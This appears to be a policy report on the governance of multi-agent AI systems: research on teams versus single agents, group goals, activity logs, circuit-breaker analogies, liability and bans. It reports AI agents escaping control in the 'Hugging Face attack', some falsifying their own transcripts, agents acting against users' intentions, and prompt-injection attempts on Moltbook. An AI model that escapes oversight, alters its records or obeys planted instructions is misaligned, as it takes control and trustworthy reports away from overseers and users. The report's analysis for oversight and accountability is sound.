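If Ngo is right about competition, single agents should tend to beat teams with the same resources, and their advantage should spread to more tasks as models improve. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest test, comparing single agents with four kinds of team across nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, the agents worked in isolation and software joined their answers. In the others, the agents worked under an orchestrator, debated as equals, or did both. Every arrangement had the same tools and a matched computing budget.

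The table shows a single agent's average success rate and how much higher or lower the team's was.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
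| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Teams did well on financial analysis because separate agents could investigate regulation, company filings and operations at the same time. The Minecraft tasks had to be done step by step. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, which left only the third with useful work. Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

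Kim and colleagues found that teams helped less where a single agent already did well, with the turning point at a single-agent success rate of about 45%. This figure is only a rough guide, because some teams still improved results on office tasks, where single agents were well above that level, and most of the software tests used just 20 tasks for each arrangement. The turning point may also have moved since the study, whose strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all more than a year old.

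If the pattern holds, better models will make teams unnecessary for more of today's tasks, as Ngo would predict. But people will also give AI harder tasks, and teams may be the first to manage those. One reader of Drexler's 2019 report expected unified systems to keep taking over new kinds of task in this way, as developers gained enough data and computing power for each.

The paper reports that errors were "amplified" 17.2 times in teams of isolated agents, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the agents' records, not the increase in failed tasks. The isolated teams failed 63% of tasks on average, while single agents failed about 53%.

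There is also a theoretical reason to expect single agents to do well. Let *C* be everything a single agent can read, *Y* the correct answer, and *M* the messages that agents in a team write from *C*. Then

I(*Y*; *M*) ≤ I(*Y*; *C*)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use this result to predict that a single agent will do at least as well as a team if it makes perfect use of what it reads. They then tested three families of models on questions that require several facts, and gave single agents and teams the same number of tokens for reasoning. Single agents matched or beat the teams except at the smallest budget, where neither could reason usefully.

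However, real models use long documents imperfectly, so a team that divides and filters the material can catch up. Tran and Kiela expect this when the material is long or noisy. The team's advantage in such cases depends on this weakness, which developers are trying to remove.

In many earlier reports of successful teams, the teams also had more chances to answer. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies to separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of extra answers. In one study, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote among five answers, with no discussion, 74.7%. Teams were not ahead in 74% of 474 comparisons with votes or with single agents on matched budgets. The nine studies include the two described above and are not a fair sample of all research, because six of them set out to question the value of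 teams. Since the vote also uses several answers, its result is evidence against discussion between agents more than against running several copies.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi identifies three situations in which communication could help: when agents have different information, when an outside check can separate good changes from bad ones, or when different models make different mistakes. Different information helps only if agents share it. In one experiment, five copies of a small model each saw only some of the evidence needed to choose between four options. They chose correctly 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing, while one copy that saw all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. All five copies shared everything they knew in only 6% of cases.

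A stronger model would probably share more, but the experiment points to a drawback of safer designs. Developers may withhold information from a component so that it cannot pursue a hidden aim, but this can also stop it from noticing what matters. Mixing models can reduce performance too. On web research, Kim and colleagues found that mixed teams under an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made only of the stronger model. They measured task success, so it remains unclear whether the mixed teams would have been better at catching a dangerous plan.

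The best arrangement can depend on the model too. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes AI systems that write programs and prove them correct. Dividing the work into subgoals was more successful than having agents work step by step when the model was Gemini 3, but less successful with GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models. Dividing the work also made progress easier for people to follow, a benefit that success rates don't measure.

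Companies may still choose teams of agents that use computing power less efficiently. Anthropic reported that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, and that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on a problem. According to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 beat a single agent by more than 90% on Anthropic's own test. A customer who wants a thorough answer quickly may be willing to pay for the extra computing power.

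### What current products keep separate

Teams will therefore probably still be used for broad searches and other work that agents can do in parallel. This falls far short of what Drexler wanted, because three hundred agents searching three hundred websites divide the labour without necessarily separating the power to plan from the power to act. None of the comparisons above tested a design in which people chose the plan.

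The Chinese company Moonshot sells one of the largest such systems. Kimi's *Agent Swarm* describes an orchestrator that directs up to 300 subagents in an organisation "designed by AI, not humans". Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* says that for an earlier version, Kimi K2.5, Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and left the subagents unchanged. It adds that the swarm reportedly scored 17.8 percentage points higher than a single agent on BrowseComp.

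This orchestrator resembles Ngo's overseer more closely than anything Drexler proposed, because it has learned to assemble a team of other agents for each task without people designing the team. Unlike the overseer, it gets its task from a user and stops when the task is done. Ngo's worry would apply much more strongly if a company gave such an orchestrator a permanent goal and left it running.

Most of the products described so far also combine general models from one developer. Anthropic's research team used two Claude models, and its advisor tool also uses two. According to the software vendor Verdent, Kimi K2.6 offers swarms of different models only as a research preview. Gemini Robotics is an exception because it has a separate model for movement. These examples suggest that developers use separate specialists where the work requires it and otherwise give a general model several roles,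 though the examples are not a survey of the market.

### Goals at the level of the group

Parts can also act as one agent while keeping separate roles. Commenters on Drexler's 2019 report discussed a planner that thinks for an hour and an executor that carries out one step at a time. Neither has a long-term goal. But if someone asks the planner how to cure cancer, its plan might include gathering resources or deceiving people who could interfere, and the executor would then do those things. People could find the dangerous aim by inspecting the plan.

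*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) shows how two components can together have a goal that neither has alone. In a common method of training AI, an *actor* chooses actions and a *critic* predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's objective is to choose actions for which the critic predicts high reward, and the critic's objective is to predict accurately. Neither has the objective of maximising the real reward, but together they behave as if they did. Someone who inspected only the two components' objectives could miss the shared goal.

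Jørgensen and colleagues use a test similar to Dennett's, in which a group is a collective agent only if treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal predicts what it does. The group's behaviour must also change when its circumstances change, which rules out goals such as being equally happy with every outcome, since any behaviour would fit that goal. They have so far applied their framework to actors and critics and to voting systems, and leave teams of language models for future work.

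*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for group-level organisation in a guessing game. Ten agents each chose a number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. They could not communicate, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten responded to "too low" by adding five, the total would jump by 50 and probably overshoot, so the agents had to react differently from one another.

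One of Riedl's measures compares the whole group with its members:

S = I(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

*V* is the group's total error in a round and *X*ₖ is agent *k*'s guess. *S* is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do when their separate contributions are added up. Riedl found signs of such organisation even with plain instructions. But the agents settled into stable, complementary roles that served the goal only when they had different personas and instructions to think about what the others might do.

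This is good evidence that a few sentences in a prompt can make a collection of agents more like a unit, but weak evidence of a group forming its own goal, because Riedl supplied the goal and the game ended when the group reached it. The OpenAI agents in July 2026 came closer, since they pursued an unauthorised aim together and handed work on to others as their own runs ended. But that lasted less than a week, and most of the agents were copies of one model with much the same individual aims. Neither case shows a group goal that persists for months while the group's members and tasks change.

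### What regulators would face

Regulators could meet any of three outcomes, and a diagram of the components would look much the same in all of them.

With *real separation*, the components have different training or abilities, and technical limits keep each to its role. Regulators could then examine a planner separately, as Cotton-Barratt and Douglas hoped. They would also have to check that the separation lasts, because it can reduce speed and performance, and the system's owner may save money by weakening it. It would be fairly easy to check that a planner follows a rule against holding passwords or sending payments, but harder to check that it has no ulterior motives.

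*Separation in name only* means that one model fills every role. In that case, regulators should not count the critic as an independent check, since the same flaw could make both the planner and the critic fail. They could still give credit for limits on access, because a copy without passwords cannot log in to a bank account, whatever its goals, unless it gets around the limit or persuades another copy to help. Regulators could also learn something about every role by examining the model once, so they could concentrate on its worst behaviour in any role.

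In a *merger*, one agent takes over planning, decisions and action, or the components reliably pursue a common goal. Regulators would then have to apply the rules they use for a single powerful agent, including any ban or licence for long-term planners, however small the components are. If one agent had taken over, they could at least test it directly. If the goal belonged only to the group as a whole, they would need something like Jørgensen's test. They could change the reward or remove a component in a controlled trial, and see whether the other components adjusted to keep pursuing the same goal.

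Among 2026 products, the most common outcome seems to be separation in name only. Real separation will probably last longest where a task needs different kinds of model or the law requires it. There is still little evidence for merger, but orchestrators are the components to watch because companies are training them to direct all the others. A company could also move a system closer to merger without replacing any models, by removing the person who approves plans or giving an orchestrator a standing goal. Regulators would therefore need to know about changes in permissions, approval and task length, as well as new models.

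## Can a system of many parts be watched, stopped and held to account?

Regulators will find out that a company has removed an approval step, or given an orchestrator a standing goal, only if somebody records the change. They also need a way to stop a system that is causing damage, and courts need a way to decide who pays for it. Every policy short of a ban relies on these three abilities, which are reasonably well developed for systems with one owner but much weaker when the agents belong to different organisations.

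### Identifiers and activity logs

A shop that receives an order from an AI agent may not know which agent sent it, or even that the customer is not a person. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed *agent identifiers*, which travel with an agent's messages and can point to further information, such as which model the agent runs on and who deployed it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposed binding an agent to a legal identity, so that someone harmed by the agent could find the person or company answerable for it.

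Identifiers are probably most advanced in payments. Mastercard launched its Agent Pay service in Australia in January 2026, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). The service lets some cardholders authorise an agent to buy things for them, and the merchant and the banks can see that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar services around the same time.

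Coverage elsewhere is patchy. Different companies' identity systems may not work together, and no institution is clearly responsible for connecting them. The agents in an Anthropic managed team share login credentials, so if a website records only the login, its records don't show which agent visited. On Moltbook, a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts, so an account name is almost no help in identifying the agent behind it.

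An *activity log* records what an agent received, what it produced and which tools it used. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies keep these logs for investigators, along with documentation of the system and its tools. Suppose an agent sends a customer's private data to a stranger. Investigators may find a web page with a hidden instruction in the agent's inputs, see in its written reasoning that it mistook the instruction for the customer's, and discover a faulty filter in the scaffolding. Each finding suggests a different repair, often by a different company.

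The log alone may not be enough to explain a failure. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes to the model's training had looked beneficial individually but may have caused the problem together. An investigator who had only the model's conversations could have described the flattery but could not have determined what caused it.

Agents may also tamper with the records. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of their own transcripts. In October 2026, METR argued that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that companies should therefore treat monitoring tools as critical to security. Later that month it reported that a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring had found several new vulnerabilities.

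One defence is to link the entries in a log so that nobody can change an old one unnoticed. Each new record *r*ₙ gets a short fingerprint

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

where H is a function that makes it practically impossible to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Because each fingerprint depends on the one before, altering the fifth record changes the fifth fingerprint and all the later ones. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest fingerprint can then detect the change. This does not help if the entry was false from the start, so the scaffolding should write the log and the agent should have no access to it.

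### When agents cross organisational boundaries

In their 2025 guide, Reid and colleagues considered only agents under one organisation's control. The 2026 framework calls this *singular governance* and adds two other settings. Under *federated governance*, several organisations accept common rules, as sellers on an online marketplace do. In an *open environment*, an agent may meet others whose owners have accepted no rules.

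When one company governs the whole system, it can read every log and change every agent's permissions. When several companies are involved, each usually has only its own records. If an order passes from a buyer's agent to a broker's and then to a supplier's, an investigator has to match three sets of records that may use different names for the same agent. If each company independently has an 80% chance of keeping usable records, an investigator could reconstruct a chain through three companies about half the time (0.8³) and through six about a quarter of the time.

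Reid and colleagues recommend a shared identity system and a shared log to which each company adds signed records of its own agents' actions. The signature prevents a company from later denying that it made a record, which is useful in a dispute, but it does not prove that the recorded action took place.

Joining the records would also reveal patterns that no company can see alone. An attacker might post an instruction telling any agent that reads it to follow an account and pass the message on. Each affected company might notice one odd request and dismiss it. A risk assessment of Moltbook found 506 attempts to plant such instructions in 72 hours. A separate disclosure showed that anyone could edit posts on the site, so a post could become dangerous after passing a safety check.

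Most companies had not yet reached this stage in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, banks, marketplaces and start-ups, and found that few deliberately connected agents across business functions. Most used agents to help staff or to do narrow jobs for customers. The consultation was small, but it suggests there is still time to agree on common records before companies come to depend on incompatible ones.

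### Incident reports

Aviation investigators learn from near misses as well as crashes, but the main AI incident databases rely mostly on public information, so they miss failures that companies discover and fix privately. Ezell and colleagues add that these databases seldom include an agent's reasoning or browsing history, which may be sensitive but which investigators often need.

The law fills only part of this gap. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also requires reports, but it defines a loss-of-control incident as one that causes death or injury. A break-in that hurts nobody could therefore not qualify, although another part of the law covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

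Companies can know much more than they tell the public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those cases.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

People can sometimes stop a failure before they understand it. The best-documented example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, described in a joint report that September.

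Share prices were already falling that day because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the company had once needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

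High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The reselling raised the trading volume, which made the investment company's program sell faster. The program was following its instructions, and as far as the regulators could tell, most of the others were too.

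At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to recover. Individual shares had no such common pause. As many trading firms withdrew, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below their levels moments before, including some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

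The regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation, and it did not mention a trader near London whom US authorities charged in 2015 with manipulating the same contracts. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The five-second pause had worked even though no one knew about him.

### How trading halts have performed since

The regulators then extended automatic pauses to shares. Under rules introduced in 2013, the price of a large company's shares normally cannot move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, every US exchange pauses trading in the shares for five minutes. The whole stock market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and larger falls can trigger longer halts.

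The SEC's market-access rule, adopted in November 2010, is meant to catch problems earlier. Brokers must automatically check orders before they reach an exchange and block any that exceed a customer's limits or look like mistakes. They may not let customers bypass these checks.

The market-wide halt got its main test in March 2020, when the pandemic triggered it four times. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members had helped design the system, so they were not neutral, but the market reopened in an orderly way each time.

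Pauses in individual shares have a more mixed record. On 24 August 2015 there were 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds held shares that had also stopped trading, so traders could not work out what the funds were worth. In June 2024, a fault in the system that publishes the price limits halted trading in about 40 shares, and Berkshire Hathaway briefly appeared to have lost more than 99% of its value. A circuit breaker that covers every venue can itself disrupt trading on all of them.

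Badly chosen limits can worsen a crash. China introduced a market-wide trading halt in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days. As prices fell toward the limit, investors seemed to hurry to sell before trading stopped, which pushed prices down to the limit.

Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012 because its own checks were inadequate. It had installed new software on only seven of its eight servers, and the eighth ran old code that kept sending orders. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market-access rule. The rule had been in force for more than a year, but Knight had not followed it.

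### What AI agents lack

The contracts at the centre of the Flash Crash traded on only one exchange, so one computer could halt all trading in them. Shares trade in many places, but US rules make those places halt together. AI agents are not confined to platforms that can be halted together. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which security researchers tricked an agent into opening a new chat connection on Telegram and taking messages from an attacker's bot. A halt on the original platform would not have affected that connection.

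Exchanges also keep common trading hours and synchronise their clocks, whereas AI agents can act at very different speeds. Some respond within seconds, while agents using the standard Moltbook software check the site every 30 minutes. A five-minute pause would stop the first kind but might not affect the second. Even in finance, a common record took a long time to build. The SEC ordered a single database of all US share trades in 2012, and the industry did not finish it until 2024.

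Every order on a stock exchange comes through a member firm that the exchange can identify and disconnect. Nobody has a comparable list of AI agents, and some agents can create others. Even if people know which agent to stop, their instruction may not reach it. In an example from the 2026 framework, a company authorises an agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a purchase above $10,000.

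These gaps are more serious when problems spread quickly. Suppose a malicious instruction starts in one agent and the number affected doubles every minute. An automatic halt after three minutes would leave eight agents affected, while a person who needed 15 minutes to respond would face more than 32,000.

The companies that supply the models may be the nearest equivalent to brokers. A supplier could suspend every agent running on a faulty model, whichever firms owned the agents, but not copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. Such a suspension would also stop many harmless agents. A stock market can close for 15 minutes with little damage, but agents that manage a hospital's patients or a city's water cannot all safely stop at once. Hospitals and water systems would each need a safe fallback, such as returning control to staff who still know how to do the work.

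Reid and colleagues suggest delaying important transactions so that people have time to cancel them. This would work well for a large purchase but would be much less useful for messages, because nobody can make another company's agent forget what it has read.

### Responsibility gaps

Stopping a failure does not compensate the people it has already harmed. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Kolt argued that AI companies spend too little on safety partly because they are unlikely to bear the cost of harms spread across society. Liability is one way to make them bear more of that cost, if a court can find someone to hold liable.

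A *responsibility gap* arises when no person or organisation can be held responsible for a harm under existing rules. In his interview with Franklin and Rachman, Christian List asks whether people should treat such harm as nobody's fault, like an avalanche, or find a way to close the gap. Companies offer a precedent for closing it, because a company may be liable for harm, and a court can make it pay, even if no employee or director is personally liable.

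When a system has one owner, courts can usually hold someone responsible without a new legal theory. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave the passenger wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

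List's comparison with companies is harder to apply to agents with different owners. A company can pay damages because it has assets, but AI agents generally own nothing, and List leaves open how anyone would punish one. A company also has its own organisation and goals. Agents that affect the same market without coordinating are more like List's crowd of pedestrians, so it would be odd to treat them as one legal person. Tomašev and colleagues' proposal to treat agents this way fits best where they do coordinate.

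### Providers and deployers in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns duties to people and organisations according to their role. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system professionally.

The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must assess its risks, document it, make it record events automatically and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and normally keep its logs for at least six months. The deployer must also tell the provider about any serious incident it discovers. A supplier of components must generally agree in writing to give the provider the information and help it needs. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025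 the European Commission proposed delaying many of them until as late as December 2027.

This division works fairly well for a managed team. An employer that combines several models into a recruitment system for its own use will usually be both the provider and the deployer of the whole system. It then has the provider's duties even if every component came from someone else.

When agents interact in a market, each may have a provider and a deployer, but nobody is the provider or deployer of the combined system. The EU AI Act also mainly sets rules for how companies behave, and leaves compensation to other laws. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

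### Three firms and one loss

Suppose three delivery firms use AI agents to charge their electric vans when power is cheap. One night the price drops and all three agents start charging at once. Each draws 400 kilowatts, which is within its firm's permitted limit, but the local transformer can supply only 1,000. The power fails, and a nearby warehouse loses $900,000 worth of frozen food. Any two of the firms could have charged at the same time without causing damage. For simplicity, assume the electricity company did nothing wrong.

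| Legal rule | Who pays the $900,000? | What if one firm is bankrupt? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if the firms could not have foreseen the overload | The warehouse bears the loss | Nothing changes |
| Negligence, if all three should have foreseen it | The three firms | The other two pay more, or the warehouse goes without that share |
| Strict liability | The three firms, even if they were careful | The other two pay more, or the warehouse goes without that share |
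| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | The firms' insurers, up to the limits of the policies | The bankrupt firm's insurer still pays |

*Negligence* requires the warehouse to show that a firm failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. Causation is fairly easy to show, because the power would have stayed on if any one of the firms had waited. If a fourth firm had also been drawing 400 kilowatts, the transformer would have failed even if one of the four had waited. Each firm could then argue that its charging made no difference, and the court would have to rely on special rules for harms with several sufficient causes.

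It is harder to show that the firms were careless. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. If the overload had a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss was $9,000 a year. If a firm could have prevented it by spending $1,000 a year to vary its charging times, and should have foreseen the problem, it was probably negligent. If nobody had heard of such an overload before, probably none of the firms was negligent, and there is a responsibility gap.

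The result may therefore depend on incident reports. Once similar overloads become public, a firm can no longer plausibly call the next one unforeseeable. This gives firms a motive to keep quiet about their own near misses, which is a good reason to make reporting compulsory.

*Strict liability* makes someone pay without proof of carelessness. Many legal systems apply it to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, but applying it to everyone who uses an AI agent would be a large change. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and make manufacturers strictly liable for defects. They would not help this warehouse, because only individuals can claim under them. It might also be hard to call any of the agents defective, since each did its job within its limit.

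Sharing strict liability among many firms weakens each firm's incentive to take precautions. With three firms, each expects to pay $3,000 a year, so each has reason to spend $1,000 on the precaution. If ten firms shared the same loss equally, each would expect to pay only $900. They might all decline to spend the $1,000, even if one firm could prevent the overload by itself and save $9,000 overall.

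*Compulsory liability insurance* ensures that money is available, but only if the insured firm is liable. Under a negligence rule, the insurers of three careful firms would pay nothing. To guarantee compensation, a legislature would have to combine insurance with strict liability or set up a fund that pays regardless of fault. The American nuclear industry has something close to this for large accidents. Each operator buys its own insurance, and if the damage exceeds it, all the operators contribute to the rest.

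Insurers would also have to consider whether agents fail together. Suppose they cover 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a year. If the failures are independent, there will usually be about ten claims a year. If every firm uses the same model and they all fail together, most years will have no claims and about one year in a hundred will have 1,000. The average is the same, but the insurers need far more money in reserve. This would give them a reason to ask which model each customer uses, which would be useful information for regulators too.

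### California's case against OpenAI

The most prominent lawsuit over a group of agents involves a single owner. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the idea of a rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It says OpenAI was at fault for testing models that it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

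Under this theory, the state can focus on what people at OpenAI knew, without having to work out what each of about 700 agents did or whether the group had intentions of its own. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models during testing, missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

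California argues that OpenAI misled people about its safety measures, in violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a *public nuisance*, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices.

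The size of the fines would depend on how the court counts violations. Xinhua reports a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication with the public as a separate violation, and OpenAI has so many users that the total could then be very large. A court order changing how OpenAI tests its models may matter more than the fines.

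No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Boone quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. Pusateri also pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack. The argument that every major laboratory had identified the problem may not help OpenAI much, since a widely known risk is easier to call foreseeable.

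Florida had already sued OpenAI on broader grounds in a different case. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state's June claims over ChatGPT included negligence and strict liability as well as public nuisance. A ruling on strict liability could affect even companies that had taken reasonable care, whereas California's case depends heavily on the claim that OpenAI failed to take such care.

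California's theory may not work for the three delivery firms, although public nuisance law can reach several companies at once. In an earlier case, California courts held three paint companies liable for lead paint in homes without requiring the state to show whose paint was in each house. But those companies had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous, whereas the delivery firms knew of no danger. On a site like Moltbook, many owners may also know very little about what the other agents are doing.

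### Who investigates

A lawsuit is meant to establish whether someone broke the law, which is only part of what other developers need to know. On 28 July 2026, METR called for outside researchers to lead or closely review investigations of serious incidents. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

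METR wants investigators to find out which models took part, whether copies worked together, whether they deceived people and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also wants them to look for the cause in training and judge whether the developer's planned fix would address it. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They might also train versions of a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

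Wijk and colleagues' brief inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, for which they had only limited access, fell well short of this. Other outside reviews have also needed a company's permission. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic could remove any passage or block publication. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their conclusions did not change. They expected different terms in future, after Anthropic announced a new policy on independent evaluators. But a reader cannot know how many critical reviews would be published intact if every company had a veto.

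Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees before anything goes wrong, so they can see how models behave inside the company and whether its monitoring works. But evaluators who work closely with a company for years may become reluctant to criticise it.

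Investigations and lawsuits can also hinder each other. The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. If the accusation is correct, it strengthens the case for legal powers to demand records. But a company that expects to be sued has a reason to record and admit less, especially about failures nobody else has noticed.

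American aviation has a partial solution. The National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence, and it publishes what it believes caused a crash. People who sue for damages can't use the board's report as evidence, although they can use much of the factual material behind it. Investigators can therefore look for the cause without deciding who should pay. A similar board for AI could collect logs from every company involved in an incident, which no single company can do now. At a September 2026 Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents, METR's president, Chris Painter, stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

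### Companies run by AI

Another way to deal with responsibility gaps would be to let an AI system run a company that people could sue. Franklin notes in the interview with List that in 2026 Argentina's government was considering legally recognizing AI-run corporations. Such a company could own property, buy insurance and pay damages, which would partly answer List's question about how to sanction an AI.

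It could also widen the gap. Shareholders normally risk only what they have invested, so a person could put $10,000 into an AI-run company whose agents then caused a $900,000 loss. If the company had no other assets or insurance, its victims could recover at most $10,000, and the person who set it up would usually owe nothing more. Someone could also divide a large operation among a hundred such companies, each with too little money to pay for serious damage.

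Ordinary companies create the same problem, but they have human directors, who in some cases can be fined, disqualified or imprisoned. An AI system has no career to lose, and its owner may be able to start another copy the next day. If a country allows companies to operate without human directors, it could require them to hold enough capital or insurance to cover the damage their agents might plausibly do. It could also make a named person responsible for keeping the records and shutting the agents down.

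## Can a ban on certain designs be defined and enforced?

Rules that require insurance and a responsible person apply to systems that people are allowed to build. To ban a system, governments must define which designs are forbidden, then find and stop people who build them anyway. They could probably do both for the few companies that train the strongest models. They would find it much harder to stop someone from connecting models that are already public into a forbidden system.

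### The same four systems under five rules

Four invented systems can show how well different definitions work.

A *laboratory* has ten specialist models, each trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Its orchestrator creates agents as it needs them, usually about 40 at a time, and they run experiments and train better models for months without anybody's approval. A *contract reader* runs 300 copies of a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations. A lead agent creates the copies, which spend a weekend reading a company's old contracts and can change only their own notes. A *forecaster* is a single model, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, that answers questions about the weather and takes no actions. An *intruder* is one open-weight model, trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, that a criminal has set up to break into computers by itself for days.

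Suppose a legislature wants to restrict the laboratory and the intruder and leave the other two alone.

| Rule | Laboratory | Contract reader | Forecaster | Intruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Missed | Left alone | Wrongly caught | Missed |
| A model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train | Caught | Left alone | Wrongly caught | Missed |
| The system works for more than 24 hours without approval | Caught | Wrongly caught | Left alone | Caught |
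| The system has more than 100 agents at once | Missed | Wrongly caught | Left alone | Missed |
| An agent can create new agents | Caught | Wrongly caught | Left alone | Missed |

Defining a ban by the number of agents works badly because the number is a poor guide to what the agents can do. It is also easy to change. For example, a system that uses several agents to read contracts at the same time could use one agent to read them one after another, which would take longer but be no safer.

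A rule against agents creating other agents has a similar problem. It would cover Anthropic's managed teams in their default setting, but the intruder's owner could get around it by starting ten more copies by hand or with an ordinary script, which is not an agent.

The autonomy rule does best here, with one mistake. The legislature could correct it by restricting only systems that can also log in to other people's computers, spend money or train models without approval. This combined rule classifies all four systems correctly, but real cases would be less clear. It would also cover a system that repairs a hospital's servers over a long weekend, which is a reason to require a licence rather than impose a ban. The laboratory could also easily comply without real oversight by paying somebody to press "approve" once a day.

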